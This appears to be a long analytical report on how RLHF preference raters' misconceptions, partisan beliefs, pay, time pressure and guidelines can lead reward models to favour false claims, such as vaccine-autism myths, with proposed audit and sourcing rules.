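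Another habit is to see trade as a contest that one country wins and the other loses. According to research on "folk-economic beliefs" cited by Schaefer and Davidson, the public tends to see international trade as harmful overall. The answers to the NAFTA question are consistent with this, since 95% of economists but 46% of the public said the agreement had left Americans better off. But in the survey by Manak and Smith, 68% said the goal of trade is both to buy and to sell, and 66% wanted negotiators to get both sides to reduce their barriers. Raters may therefore be more receptive to a false claim about a particular trade deal than to the general claim that trade is a contest.

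People often miss indirect effects. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Listening to Australians* (2026) reports that many respondents knew higher interest rates slow the economy, but only about a quarter expected inflation to fall as a result. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, give the example of a voter who sees interest rates and prices rise together and blames the central bank for the inflation it is trying to reduce.

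*Understanding Support for Cost-Ineffective Environmental Policy Instruments* (Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues, 2026) found that Americans expect pollution taxes and similar measures to raise energy bills more than environmental standards do, while environmental economists disagree. The cost of meeting a standard is harder to see than a tax because it reaches customers through higher prices. Videos explaining how companies pass on costs moved people's beliefs closer to the economists'. This suggests that a correction should explain the step people miss, since citing experts did little in Sapienza and Zingales's study.

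### The case against treating disagreement as error

Sapienza and Zingales did not attribute the disagreement to public ignorance alone. When they asked people what fuel standards would do to car prices, 70% expected prices to rise, so most people knew that standards cost money too. They then asked those who preferred standards whether they would accept a petrol tax if the government promised to offset it by cutting their other taxes. Only 17% changed their minds, and about half of the others said they didn't trust the government to keep the promise. Economists had assumed that the government would return the money, but the public's doubt is a prediction about politics and may be correct.

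People also have different groups in mind when they answer. In an interview for WAMC's *Real economists study fake candidate* (2013), Sapienza suggested that economists average effects over the whole country, while other people may think of themselves, people they know or those who lose out. Of the respondents who said NAFTA had made the average citizen worse off, 20% explained that they were personally worse off. They may have accurately reported what happened to them, even though this is a poor answer to a question about the average.

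Ordinary people may also read questions less literally than economists do. About 92% of the economists agreed that the 2009 stimulus had reduced unemployment, but only 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Public agreement was nearly the same for both statements, at 46% and 43%, perhaps because people took both to be asking "was it a good idea?" A rater comparing two answers about the stimulus could likewise reject a true statement about unemployment because they opposed the policy.

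Agreement among economists isn't proof, either. The Chicago panel draws on a few elite departments, whose members may share assumptions as well as knowledge. In 2012, all 35 economists who answered agreed that trade with China makes most Americans better off, and Law & Liberty's *Free Trade's Origin Myth* cites this unanimity as a sign that the profession won't admit any problem. Agreement is stronger evidence when it rests on measurement, as it does with tariffs. On greedflation, the Observatory's main supporting example is a British inquiry that found no evidence of supermarkets driving up food prices, so it reveals little about large companies in the US. Of the labels that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use for claims, "contested" fits greedflation better than "invalid".

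Using raters with some economics training would not be enough to correct these errors. In the Observatory's comparison, people who rated their own knowledge of economics highly held views no closer to the experts' than anyone else's. Schaefer and Davidson found that the 91 people in their sample with economics degrees were more likely than those with no training to call tariffs justified and to say they protect jobs.

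### Splitting the fact from the value

The solution is to limit misconception pairs to claims about what a policy would do and leave out judgments about whether its results are worth having. People treat these two questions separately. In the experiment Jo describes, evidence about past tariffs changed what people expected to happen to prices and jobs but had little effect on their political support.

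Without the split, a rater may choose an answer because it condemns profiteering, and the reward model may learn to favour that answer's false claim about supply as well. The split has five steps:

1. Rewrite the policy question as a comparison between what happens with the policy and what happens without it.
2. Take out words that carry a judgment, such as "excessive", "better off" or "worth it".
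3. Say which outcome the claim is about, for whom and over what period.
4. Check the evidence for each factual claim, and drop any that remains open.
5. Write two answers that disagree only about a refuted claim and take the same position, or none, on the value question.

**"Buy American" rules.** The survey statement contains at least three implicit factual claims. One is that the rules create jobs at the companies that win the contracts. In comments published by the Kent Clark Center, which now runs the Chicago panel, the economists mostly accept this claim. Richard Schmalensee of MIT expected "some positive effect", though a large one would have surprised him.

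Another claim is that the rules noticeably raise total manufacturing employment. Most of the panel rejected this, but Christopher Udry of Northwestern called the effect on aggregate employment unclear, and James Stock of Harvard made an exception for military production. The claim is therefore too uncertain for a misconception pair. A third claim is that the rules cost taxpayers nothing. This is false wherever the rules have any effect, because they change a purchase only when the government would otherwise have bought a foreign product, usually for its lower price or better quality. Udry also thought the jobs came at a relatively high cost.

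Whether those jobs are worth the extra money is a question of values. In a fair misconception pair, one answer would say that the rules create jobs at no cost to taxpayers, and the other would say that they support jobs at some companies but make purchases more expensive. Neither would say whether the government should adopt the rules. The 76% in the survey includes people who were thinking only of the first claim, so it can't be used as the share of people who believe the third.

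**A ban on price gouging.** "Serve the US economy well" and "excessive" both carry judgments, but the effects on prices and supplies are factual questions. Supporters are right that an enforced ban will hold prices down. The disputed claim is that the goods would also stay as easy to find. At a lower price, more people want to buy, and sellers have less reason to bring in extra stock from elsewhere.

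However, the effect of a price cap depends on the market. A company with little competition can raise its price by selling less, so a cap could make it sell more. The survey statement was about companies with revenues above $1 billion, some of which may face little competition, so that claim should stay out of the data. A safer comparison would be about portable generators after a storm, in a town where many shops sell them. In one answer, a price cap would make it easier for everyone to find a generator. In the other, a cap would keep the price down for those who get one, but shops would probably run out sooner.

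The value question is who should get the generators when there are too few. Selling them to whoever pays most favours the rich, while a price cap favours people who arrive early. A rater can prefer the cap for that reason and still know that the shops will run out. Both answers should therefore leave the choice to the user.

No survey measures what share of people believe either of these narrower claims. The 0.62 for price gouging is the share who support the whole proposal, and the share who are wrong about supplies could be much lower. An auditor who can question the raters should ask about supplies and fairness separately.

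## Politically divided facts and the politics of raters

Party loyalty explained little of the gap between economists and the public, but it matters much more for some other facts. Two groups of American raters with the same ages and schooling can therefore label the same misconception pair differently if they differ in party. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to believe false claims about vaccines, while Democrats are more likely to believe that attempts on Donald Trump's life were staged.

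### False beliefs on both sides

The vaccine figures below come from an April 2025 YouGov poll of 1,067 adult US citizens. The election figure comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,557 adults, described in The Star's *Trump's election fraud claims spread distrust before midterms, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2026).

The rest come from a 2026 poll for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. It asked about claims that three events were staged: a shooting at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, in 2024, an assassination attempt at Trump's Florida golf club the same year, and a shooting at the White House Correspondents' Dinner in April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and Mediaite's *A Quarter of Americans and 34% of Democrats Believe the WHCD Shooting* both note that there is no evidence for any of these claims.

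| False claim | Democrats who believe it | Republicans who believe it | False answer preferred, all-Democratic pool | False answer preferred, all-Republican pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2020 election was stolen from Trump | – | 63% | – | 51% |
| Vaccines can permanently alter your DNA | 8% | 41% | 7% | 34% |
| The COVID-19 vaccine is the deadliest ever | 8% | 41% | 7% | 34% |
| Vaccines have been shown to cause autism | 5% | 34% | 5% | 28% |
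| The Butler shooting was staged | 42% | 7% | 35% | 7% |
| The 2026 dinner shooting was staged | 34% | 13% | 28% | 11% |
| The golf club attempt was staged | 26% | 7% | 22% | 7% |

The last two columns apply the formula under the usual assumptions about checking. They count everyone who did not state the belief as rejecting it, so they are minimums. If all those people were undecided instead, Democratic raters would prefer the Butler falsehood 58% of the time, and Republican raters would prefer the autism falsehood 55% of the time. Many people probably are undecided about whether the attacks were real, judging by the headline of OPB's *New poll finds a majority of Americans unsure if attempts on Trump's* (2026).

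These figures can't show which party is wrong more often, because pollsters choose which claims to ask about. They are also only a loose guide to which false beliefs enter preference data. Chatbot users probably ask about vaccine safety far more often than about whether a shooting was staged, so vaccine myths have more chances to enter the data.

An error that attracts less attention may do better with raters than most of these. In the same survey, YouGov found that 47% of Americans believe the federal government requires schoolchildren to have certain vaccines, while 28% correctly said it only recommends them. States set the requirements. The formula gives 39% to 49% for the false answer, depending on how many of the others were undecided.

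### How far a pool's party balance can move the labels

OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT contractors and Anthropic's survey of its HH-RLHF workers didn't report political views, so the evidence on raters' politics comes mainly from academic studies. In the US sample of 200 MTurk workers mentioned earlier, 46% were Democrats and 28% were Republicans. Nearly half of the people who labelled Dutch news articles for *DpgMedia2019* (2019) called themselves left-leaning, and only about 20% called themselves right-leaning. Both groups leaned left, but two small academic samples can't establish the politics of a commercial pool.

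The effect of a lean can be calculated by weighting the parties' beliefs in the same way as those of age groups earlier. Take the MTurk proportions and assume that the remaining 26% of raters believe each claim at the national rate, which is 22% for vaccines and autism and 24% for Butler:

Vaccines and autism: 0.46 × 5 + 0.28 × 34 + 0.26 × 22 = 17.5%

Butler: 0.46 × 42 + 0.28 × 7 + 0.26 × 24 = 27.5%

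This pool prefers the autism falsehood about 4 percentage points less often than a pool that mirrors the country, and the Butler falsehood about 3 points more often. Replacing American raters with Indian ones changed the raw-milk result by about 20 points, so a change of country matters much more than an ordinary partisan lean.

Party could still matter a lot if a few raters supply most of the labels on political prompts and happen to share a party. The figures for one-party pools would then apply. Raters outside the US, such as contractors in Manila, may never have heard the theories about Butler. Most raters in such a pool could be undecided, so the better-written answer would probably win.

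### Studies in which raters' politics changed their labels

The clearest older example concerns climate change. Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, had 398 MTurk workers judge whether 2,050 statements from news articles agreed with, disagreed with or were neutral about the view that global warming is a serious concern. Eight workers judged each statement. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other workers to choose "agree", so if other workers chose it 38% of the time, Republicans would choose it about 40%.

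Luo and colleagues had expected the effect to run in this direction. Someone who doubts global warming is more likely to read a sentence as exaggerating the threat, and so to label it as alarmed. The workers were asked what a sentence meant, not whether it was true. A rater's politics could affect preference data in the same way, by making a mild correction sound like a lecture.

Newer work has examined such differences in trained models. For *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), researchers had Democrats, Republicans and independents label comments on news about LGBTQ+ people, including whether a comment counted as "hope speech". They then trained a separate model on each group's labels. The models agreed with each other more than the human groups did, but still showed political differences. These labels were mostly judgments of tone and value, so the result may not apply to factual claims.

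Party names can also affect judgments directly. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) cites research in which human coders used party labels as a shortcut when judging political statements, and reports that language models do the same, so replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. An auditor can avoid some of it by leaving party names out of both answers in a misconception pair, unless the claim is about a party.

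### Do raters believe what partisans tell pollsters?

Some people support their side by giving poll answers that they know or suspect are false. Political scientists call this expressive responding. Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Trump's in 2017, and asked which one contained more people. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but 15% of Trump voters chose the other photograph, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton voters. Comparing two photographs takes no political knowledge, so many of the 15% were probably showing support for Trump.

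Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered people small payments for correct answers to factual questions on which the parties differ. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank by more than half, and by about 80% when the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know". This suggests that many partisans had no firm belief and had guessed in their party's favour.

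However, in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?*, Berinsky (2018) tested several ways of discouraging expressive answers about political rumours and found little sign that people had been insincere. Paying people for correct answers may also lead them to give the answer they expect the researcher to mark as correct, whether or not they believe it.

Like respondents in an ordinary poll, paid raters usually earn the same for a false choice as for a true one. But they have less reason to cheer for their party, since choosing between two answers about measles doesn't show anyone which side they support. Raters whose work a reviewer checks also have a reason to predict the reviewer's choice, which works much like payment for accuracy if the reviewer knows the evidence. This incentive has no effect if nobody checks the political prompts.

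Polls probably overstate how often partisan raters would choose these falsehoods, especially those that work as slogans. If a fifth of the Republicans who call the 2020 election stolen don't really believe it, the formula's result for an all-Republican pool falls from 51% to 41%. However, preference labels usually force a choice, so people who would have taken the payment for "don't know" still have to pick an answer. If they guess in their party's favour, the formula is wrong to assume that undecided raters split evenly on these claims. A developer could test this by paying a random half of the raters a bonus for accuracy on misconception pairs and comparing the gap between parties in each half.

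### What companies tell raters about politics

In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, OpenAI (2023) published part of its guidelines for the reviewers who rated ChatGPT's answers. On contentious topics, ChatGPT was to describe the viewpoints of people and movements without taking sides. If a user asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, it was to write one without adding qualifications. OpenAI says that reviewers should not favour any political group and that any resulting bias is a bug.

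In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and said it intended to use the document to guide researchers and data labellers. In one example, the chatbot has explained that the Earth is roughly a sphere, and the user replies that it is flat. The recommended reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs, and the reply marked as worse repeated the scientific consensus. A rater who followed that example would reward the answer that did not challenge the misconception. The February 2025 version instructs the assistant to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support.

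Journalists have described other companies' instructions:

- Business Insider reported in 2025 that xAI's training documents told its "tutors", who help to train the chatbot Grok, to watch for "woke ideology". xAI describes its aim for Grok as seeking the truth.
- Politico reported in 2025 that contractors who evaluated Apple's chatbot received revised guidelines after Trump returned to office, with diversity policies added to the controversial topics. Apple said that claims of a change in its approach were false.

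In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes recent training that relies less on raters' opinions. The company says it rewards answers that match a written list of traits, some of which concern political balance.

Telling raters not to take sides can backfire on factual claims. Suppose one answer states that the 2020 election was not stolen, and another reports that Americans disagree about whether it was. A rater who is trying to be neutral may prefer the second, although it leaves the misconception uncorrected. Instructions should therefore state that correcting a refuted claim doesn't count as taking a side. Telling raters to follow reliable sources helps only if they know which sources are reliable, and this has become harder to judge in the US.

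### When an official source changes its position

Until November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, stated on its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November it changed the page to say that the evidence does not support the claim that vaccines don't cause autism, on the grounds that studies "have not ruled out" a link with infant vaccines. Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) reported that a health department spokesman told reporters the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science", and that other pages on the CDC's website still reported no link.

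The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. According to a footnote, the department kept it because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, whose vote had helped confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, as health secretary.

The page changed again in July 2026, while the Senate was considering a new CDC director. *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC's website on vaccines* (Owermohle, 2026) quotes the new text as "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism". Cassidy called the edit "a sign of good faith". But *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported the next day that the website still described the claim that vaccines don't cause autism as not evidence-based.

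A rater told to trust official websites could therefore check carefully and still reward the misconception. In the formula, this raises e, the rate at which raters who check pick the false answer. Suppose raters hold the beliefs found in KFF's poll on the MMR vaccine and autism, and check half of all claims. If 5% of those who check choose the false answer, it wins 16% of the time. If 95% choose it because they all follow the CDC's wording, it wins 61% of the time. That is a worst case, but asking raters to check more often can make the data worse when the source is wrong.

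Surveys suggest the real effect would be smaller. In a November 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, half of Americans did not know which message about autism was on the CDC's site, and only 20% picked the updated wording (Medical Economics, 2025). Patrick Jamieson, a director at the center, thinks the old heading contributed to the confusion. A rater who glanced at the heading would have chosen the correct answer.

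The same survey asked whose advice on vaccine safety people would accept if the CDC and the American Medical Association (AMA) disagreed. SSRS, which conducted it, reported that 35% chose the AMA and 16% the CDC, and that the AMA led among supporters of every party. Adults aged 18 to 29 were the only age group to favour the CDC, by 24% to 19%. Since raters tend to be young, they may be more likely than the general public to follow the CDC.

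The new wording also persuades people of both parties. In an experiment described in Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026), more than 2,900 US adults read either the old or the new CDC statement. Those who read the new one perceived a higher risk of side effects and were less willing to vaccinate, whatever their politics. A chatbot answer that uses the phrase "have not ruled out" could therefore win over Democratic raters who would reject a flat claim that vaccines cause autism.

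### Choosing a source when official bodies disagree

Raters need a rule for these cases, and the developer should write it before labelling begins. The CDC case suggests five steps:

1. Ask what new evidence came with the change. Demasi, in *CDC Quietly Rewrites Its Vaccine–Autism Guidance*, who welcomed the revision, lists the reviews that the CDC cited on infant vaccines. They date from 1991, 2012 and 2021, so none was new. Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence of a link by August 2026, according to Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*.
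2. Compare bodies that don't answer to the same politicians. The AMA and the Infectious Diseases Society of America both objected to the change, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center notes. The World Health Organization restated in December 2025 that the evidence shows no link, according to Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026).
3. Read the largest studies. Rubio (2026), in *Cuidado con las afirmaciones falsas de los CDC sobre vacunas y autismo*, describes a 2019 study of children born in Denmark to Danish-born mothers between 1999 and 2010, which found no higher risk of autism after the MMR vaccine. ma.hu's *2,5 millió gyermeket vizsgáltak* (2026) reports the same result for 2,560,035 US children.
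4. Word the claim as narrowly as the evidence allows. Demasi notes that the revised CDC page still cited "high strength of evidence" for finding no association between the MMR vaccine and autism. A misconception pair about MMR is therefore much safer than one about "vaccines".
5. Save a dated copy of the source with each label. Two raters who consulted the CDC's page in October and December 2025 would have read opposite statements.

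These steps let a private company overrule a government agency, and a supporter of Kennedy could fairly object that this lets the company's politics influence the result. The best safeguard is to apply the same steps to changes the company welcomes. The July 2026 edit was part of a negotiation over a nominee, so it is no better evidence than the November 2025 edit. A change backed by large new studies would be a reason to update the label, whoever ordered it.

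### When to call a claim contested

When auditors mark a claim as contested, they normally leave it out of the count of rewarded misconceptions. They should mark a claim this way only if researchers who know the evidence disagree about it and can cite studies that support each side. A dispute between political parties, or between a health secretary and paediatricians, is not enough.

The phrase "not ruled out" fails this test. Rubio reports that, according to experts, scientists can't prove that no link exists, just as they can't prove that a person can't fly, but they can reject the idea once enough good studies have failed to find a link.

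The table applies the labels from Bhattacharjee and colleagues to six claims.

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The MMR vaccine causes autism | Invalid | Large studies looked for the effect and did not find it |
| An infant vaccine that nobody has studied separately causes autism | Unsupported | Missing research is not evidence of a link |
| Social media causes depression in teenagers | Contested | Researchers have published evidence on both sides |
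| The 2020 election was stolen | Invalid | Courts, recounts and audits found no fraud that could have changed the result |
| The Butler shooting was staged | Invalid | Gunfire killed a man in the crowd, and no evidence of staging has emerged |
| Voters should have to show identification | Value-based | The 77% support in the Reuters/Ipsos poll measures a preference |

If an audit excluded claims as contested because the parties differ widely on them, it would miss most of the errors it is meant to find. In the first table, five of the six vaccine and staging claims divide the parties by more than 20 percentage points. Excluding those five would leave only the golf club claim, which has the fewest believers.

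## Time, pay and instructions: when raters check and when they guess

A rule for choosing between sources only helps if raters open the sources. The formula's usual look-up rate of one claim in five is an assumption, because developers don't publish how often their raters check claims. A better estimate should start from how long raters get for a task, how much pay they lose by working slowly, and what their instructions say about truth.

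### How much checking fits into a task

If each answer in a preference pair makes ten checkable claims and each check takes a minute, checking everything takes 20 minutes. A rater with five minutes could check five of the 20 claims, or a quarter, if reading the answers took no time. If reading takes two minutes, the rater has time for three checks (15%), or only one (5%) in a three-minute task.

These numbers are illustrative, but the differences between them affect how often a false answer wins. In the WHO survey, two-thirds of people believed that antibiotics cure colds and flu. If raters who check still go wrong 5% of the time, the false answer wins 51% of comparisons when raters check a quarter of the claims, 57% when they check 15%, and 64% when they check 5%. The correction wins most comparisons only if raters check more than about 27% of claims.

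However, raters can choose which claims to check. The two answers in a misconception pair contradict each other, and a rater who notices the contradiction can spend the first minute on it. Even a rater who picks five of the 20 claims at random has about a 45% chance of checking the disputed one, because each answer contains a version of it. At that rate the false answer would win only 39% of the time.

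But people who are sure of something see no reason to look it up. If believers check 10% of the time and everyone else checks 40%, the average check rate is still one in five, but the false answer about colds wins 61% of the time, compared with 54% if both groups check equally often.

Pay per task also discourages checking. At one dollar a task, again as an illustration, a rater who takes four minutes earns $15 an hour, one who takes 12 minutes earns $5, and one who checks all 20 claims earns at most $3. Each extra minute lowers the rater's hourly earnings, while the developer gets the benefit. Hourly pay removes this penalty, provided the employer also allows the time.

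### Reported time limits and pay

The shortest reported limit is three minutes per task. A 2023 Bloomberg investigation found that raters judging answers from Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, sometimes had only that long, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. A freelance writer who rated answers for several outside companies recalls in SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* that there was too little time for a considered result.

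Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (October 2026) describes a rater, whom it calls Victoria, who was working on a contract for a leading AI lab when the client sharply cut the time for each task. The platform then withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Raters in this position have a strong reason to stop before the limit, even if they are paid by the hour. The workforce on her project also tripled, and her billable hours fell from 20 a week to three over her last two weeks.

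These accounts come from people who chose to talk to journalists, so they probably overrepresent unhappy workers. The 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were, on the whole, happy with the task and thought the pay fair. But Victoria's experience seems fairly common. Josh Dzieza, a journalist cited in Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), interviewed more than 30 platform workers, and nearly all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended, and days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16.

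Pay varies widely. In January 2023, raters employed by Appen, a labelling company that works for Google, got their first raise, to $14 or $14.50 an hour from roughly $10 to $13, according to Michigan Public's *Google's ghost workers are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023). OpenAI's Project Lily, in which contractors rate answers to real ChatGPT conversations, reportedly pays over $50 an hour. In November 2026, Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertised up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines and up to $180 an hour for US doctors.

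The table shows what a rater's time would cost at these rates, excluding the vendor's margin, for a three-minute judgment and for the 20 minutes needed to check everything in the example above.

| Raters | Hourly pay | Three minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier, Tagalog, Philippines (advertised maximum) | $7.50 | $0.38 | $2.50 |
| Outlier, Swahili, Tanzania (advertised maximum) | $12.50 | $0.63 | $4.17 |
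| Appen raters for Google, 2023 | $14.50 | $0.73 | $4.83 |
| Project Lily, 2026 | $50 | $2.50 | $16.67 |
| Outlier, US doctors (advertised maximum) | $180 | $9.00 | $60.00 |

A full check at the Philippine rate costs about as much as three minutes of a Project Lily reviewer's time. A developer can therefore get checked labels on everyday factual claims fairly cheaply by paying raters for more time.

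Outlier advertises hourly rates, but *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that such platforms pay contractors per task. If so, raters who check carefully will earn less than the advertised rate, and many can't afford that. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* describes a study of 35 European Outlier workers who earned an average of €1,214 a month from the platform. Many relied on it for 70% to 100% of their income.

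Fixed shifts don't necessarily remove the pressure. A Kenyan who worked nights for Sama, an outsourcing company, told Arends that Meta's tracking system recorded everything from her bathroom breaks to her daily productivity.

Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle Californian workers' claims over unpaid wages and expenses, but they deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. The judge had not given the settlement final approval by 17 November 2026. A lawsuit in Texas accuses Mercor, which supplies raters to OpenAI, of monitoring workers' screens and deducting hours before paying them. No court has yet established whether that is true.

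### Rating subjects they don't know

Extra time helps less when raters can't understand the sources they find. Raters without specific expertise judged Bard's answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*.

Google expected raters to grade some answers from their current knowledge, according to Popular Science's description of its training documents. That doesn't rule out a search, but it makes the rater's existing beliefs the starting point. In another type of task, raters saw a question, Bard's answer, and several AI-written sentences with their sources. Google warned them that such sentences may misrepresent the evidence or add to it. A rater who compares a sentence with its source can catch these errors, but may still accept a myth if the source repeats it.

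Until December 2024, Gemini raters who worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise. Citing internal guidance that TechCrunch saw, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that Google then changed the rule. The new wording was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip prompts with large parts missing, or with harmful content that required a consent form.

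Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question that a rater with no scientific background could previously skip. One contractor objected that skipping was meant "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

Google told Engadget that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. By Google's account, the ratings are not training data, but they could still influence which version of a model looks better. A myth that many raters share would affect that comparison too.

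Under the new rule, a label can also reflect presentation alone, because a rater who can judge only the presentation of two cardiology answers will choose the better-presented one, whichever is true. The rater's note would let a developer discard or discount that label, but only if the note stays attached to it, so buyers of such data need the notes too.

Raters have little power to change such rules. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 contractors who had sought better pay and conditions and tried to unionise. Two of them have complained to the US labour board that the company dismissed them unfairly.

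### What the instructions say about truth

While contractors were labelling InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The reward model learned from the training labels, so an auditor who read only the evaluation instructions would overestimate how much weight those labels gave to truth.

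Even the evaluation rules let a less truthful answer win if three conditions held:

- it was much more helpful than the other answer
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task was not in a high-stakes area, such as medical or legal advice

This protects some facts better than others. Recommending antibiotics for a cold is medical advice, so an answer that corrects the mistake should win no matter how unhelpful it seems. But an otherwise excellent answer that says foreigners pay US tariffs could win if the rater considers the error small.

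The printed rules don't explain how a rater should find out whether something is true. They warn against "clearly false information" and give the example of a claim that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. If a user asks why she went to jail, the chatbot should refute the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. Most raters would recognise that error without a search, but they would be much less likely to recognise a popular misconception, because by definition many of them believe it.

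By contrast, the flat-Earth example in OpenAI's first Model Spec marked the correction as the worse reply. The two rules don't strictly conflict, because the chatbot had already explained the Earth's shape once, but raters could easily confuse them in a three-minute task.

Outlier's general instructions, quoted in La Nación, ask raters to read a conversation, judge two answers, decide which is better and justify the choice. A Spanish mathematician who works there said that project criteria cover whether an answer follows instructions, has correct information, suits the occasion and is well formatted. The rater then picks an overall winner. Correctness is one of four criteria, so a false answer can still win the comparison.

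In many of his tasks, the rater also writes the prompt, and at least one of the two answers must contain an error. The rater knows there is a mistake to find, which probably encourages checking.

Project Lily puts even less weight on facts. Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) revealed the project from leaked documents. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* says reviewers summarise what the user wanted, then rate several answers from one to seven. Their work is meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and more restrained, with fewer emojis. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says they don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that other teams probably do that.

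Whether a mistake seems obvious depends on what the reviewer already believes. A reviewer who thinks antibiotics cure colds won't flag that claim and may flag a correction of it. For labels like these, it is reasonable to assume that reviewers look nothing up. The pressure against sycophancy should help when a user states a misconception, but only if the reviewer recognises it as one.

One reviewer also said the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, and Victoria complained that the rubrics changed constantly. An auditor should therefore record which version of the instructions applied to each batch of labels.

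### How firm the judgments are

Choice blindness is people's failure to notice that someone has replaced their choice with one they rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested it on 50 Prolific participants, who each compared 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF. After four of the 20 choices, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify it.

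Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant chose an answer that attributed the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu's result is better evidence about written justifications than about how many preference labels are wrong. Participants wrote fluent justifications for answers they had rejected moments earlier. Outlier asks raters for justifications, and a buyer might take a fluent one as a sign that the rater read and checked the answer. The result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because real labelling tools record the first choice and don't swap it. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and stayed quiet, since Wu counted only explicit statements, and some justifications described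 the answer they had originally chosen.

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some of the labels. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for a small model, and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy on test pairs barely fell at first, dropping 0.9 percentage points in the smaller model at 10% wrong labels, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would probably miss the damage.

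The effect of the wrong labels depended heavily on which pairs had them. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs whose scores were furthest apart or the pairs whose scores were closest. The smaller model's preferred answer changed in 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second.

None of this work tested misconceptions. Randomly swapping labels moves every preference closer to an even split, so it can narrow a correction's lead over a myth but can't by itself make the myth win. If the false answer wins 31% of comparisons and 16% of labels are then swapped, it wins 37%. Misconceptions are more harmful than random errors because the raters who believe them all err in the same direction. They may also do the most damage on claims that divide raters evenly, such as those about raw milk in an Indian rater pool. Wu's swaps hurt most on close pairs of this kind.

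Some raters don't try to pick the better answer. A contractor who has trained models for several companies admitted choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. If one rater in ten chose at random, the false answer's 31% would rise to 33%. If one in ten deliberately picked the answer they thought was worse, it would rise to 35%.

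Ghafouri and colleagues looked at raters who try but are inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. The more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Age, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a developer can't screen for it with a demographic survey. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters gives a better reward model.

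These were judgments of harm. Factual claims differ because a rater who firmly believes a myth will answer consistently. A consistency test would mostly remove raters with no opinion on the claim and keep the believers, so passing it shows that a rater's answers are stable but doesn't show that they are true.

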